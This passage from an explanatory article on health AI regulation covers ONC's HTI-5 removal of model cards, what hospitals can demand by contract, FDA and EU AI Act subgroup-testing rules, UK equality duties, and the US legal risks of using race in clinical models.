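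ONC instead removed the model cards, although a large majority of the comments on them opposed their removal. It had planned to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but when it finalised the rule on 26 October 2026 it cut only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or monitor how performance drifts (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter requirements will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

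### What hospitals can still ask for

From 28 December 2026, hospitals will still have a duty to prevent discrimination but will lose a standard source of the information they need to do so, as Bonta's letter warned. The change could also weaken enforcement, because HHS may consider, among other factors, what the developer told the hospital, and a hospital that was told little has a better excuse.

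A contract can replace the lost requirement. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 items in every purchase agreement and again with each update. A hospital could also request, for each racial group, the number of patients tested, the number with the disease, and the true and false positives at the threshold it plans to use. With these numbers, it can calculate the model's net benefit for each group and compare it with treating everyone or no one. The federal model card never guaranteed that hospitals could do this. Large health systems can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

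Records of a tool in use can reveal more than its model card. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Documents released after a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed its decisions. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). If Medicare added each patient's race to these records, it could see whether the AI's errors affect one racial group more than others.

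State law may go further than the federal duty to identify tools. In 2025, California Attorney General Bonta issued advice on uses of AI that could break state law, such as a system that uses past insurance claims to decide who gets care and so denies services to groups that had poor access before. This example closely matches the care-management algorithm, and it applies whether or not race is an input. The advice is the attorney general's interpretation of the law rather than a court ruling.

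### Medical devices

ONC defended the removal of model cards by arguing that the safety of algorithms falls to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. The FDA reviews medical devices, including AI software that reads scans, before companies can sell them. But many predictive tools in electronic records fall outside its review, as Nonalgorithmic points out, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as patients' only federal protection.

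In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for the products it does review. It recommends testing performance in subgroups, including by race and ethnicity, but such guidance does not bind companies. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that only 3.6% of the public documents gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the study, so at most 3.6% could have reported performance by race. Companies may have given the FDA more data in confidence, but a hospital choosing between products can't use it.

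A company that followed the recommendation fully would still report only accuracy. A review of the software alone would have missed the widening gap among primary care doctors in the skin-disease experiment.

### The European Union and Britain

European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and generally forbids its use without a specific legal ground, so developers may be unable to check lawfully whether a model fails one group. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers must examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. To do so, they may exceptionally use data on race if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access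 to the data, not share the data with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The permission is useful, but it suits a single check during development better than years of monitoring, because a developer that has deleted the data cannot use it to check whether the model still works for each group five years later. Article 10 also does not require a comparison with the care that patients would get without the model.

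These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. So European hospitals that buy such a device today can't assume that its developer has made the check.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including NHS hospitals, to have "due regard" to the need to end discrimination and advance equality between racial groups. This duty applies whatever a model's inputs are. A hospital must consider these needs before making a decision, but the duty doesn't require a particular figure or result.

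In *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that studies ethnic inequalities in health, urged the NHS to involve patients from diverse communities early in the development of AI. It made the call in September, after a national meeting in July, and published its paper to coincide with a national commission's recommendations on regulating AI in health care. Early involvement could have helped with several of the problems described above, since patients may know about a delay or a barrier that never appears in the records. But the call is not binding, and involving patients does not replace measuring what happens to them.

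### Required, permitted or at risk in the United States?

American hospitals also have to consider that an effort to help one racial group could legally count as discrimination against another. The risk differs greatly depending on whether a hospital measures results by race, uses race in a model or distributes care by race.

Measuring a model's results for each racial group is the safest course. The nondiscrimination rule arguably requires it, because nobody can make a reasonable effort to reduce a risk without finding out how large it is. But the rule never mentions outcomes, and unequal results may not count as discrimination at all. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 2001 the Supreme Court read Title VI itself as forbidding only intentional discrimination, and in April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give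 low priority to cases about unintended unequal effects. A hospital that never checks its models therefore probably faces little risk of federal enforcement at present. It is also hard to see who could complain about a hospital that does check, because checking does not itself change any patient's care.

Using race as an input is more open to legal challenge. HHS chose not to ban it in the nondiscrimination rule, and instead requires covered organizations to identify tools that use race and mitigate the risk of discrimination. Critics can argue that Title VI forbids giving two otherwise identical patients different recommendations because of race. They can cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The Court objected that the racial categories were crude, and critics of using them in medicine make the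 same objection.

Defenders of race-aware models have a good legal argument when treatment is plentiful. The Court stressed that university places are limited, so an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another, whereas a more accurate estimate of one patient's heart risk takes nothing from anyone else. This argument fails when treatment is rationed. The GUIDE panel would let developers use race in rationed decisions mainly when doing so reduces disparities, so a hospital that followed its advice would be using race where the legal risk is greatest. The Court was not ruling on medicine, and lower courts may draw the line elsewhere. Runquist offers health systems criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model, which would at least give them a written reason to show a court.

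Remedies also differ in legal risk. Correcting a label, collecting more records or replacing an equation for everyone changes the model without treating any patient differently by race, so these carry the least risk. A separate decision threshold for one group is easier to challenge in court, even if it only corrects a miscalibrated score. The transplant network went further when it returned waiting time only to Black candidates. Its best defence is that it was repairing a specific error, with a blood test as proof in each case. The Supreme Court has accepted that repairing specific, identified discrimination may justify using race, but only if the original discrimination was unlawful. A court might decide that the kidney equation was a scientific mistake and not a violation of the law, which would make this defence much weaker.
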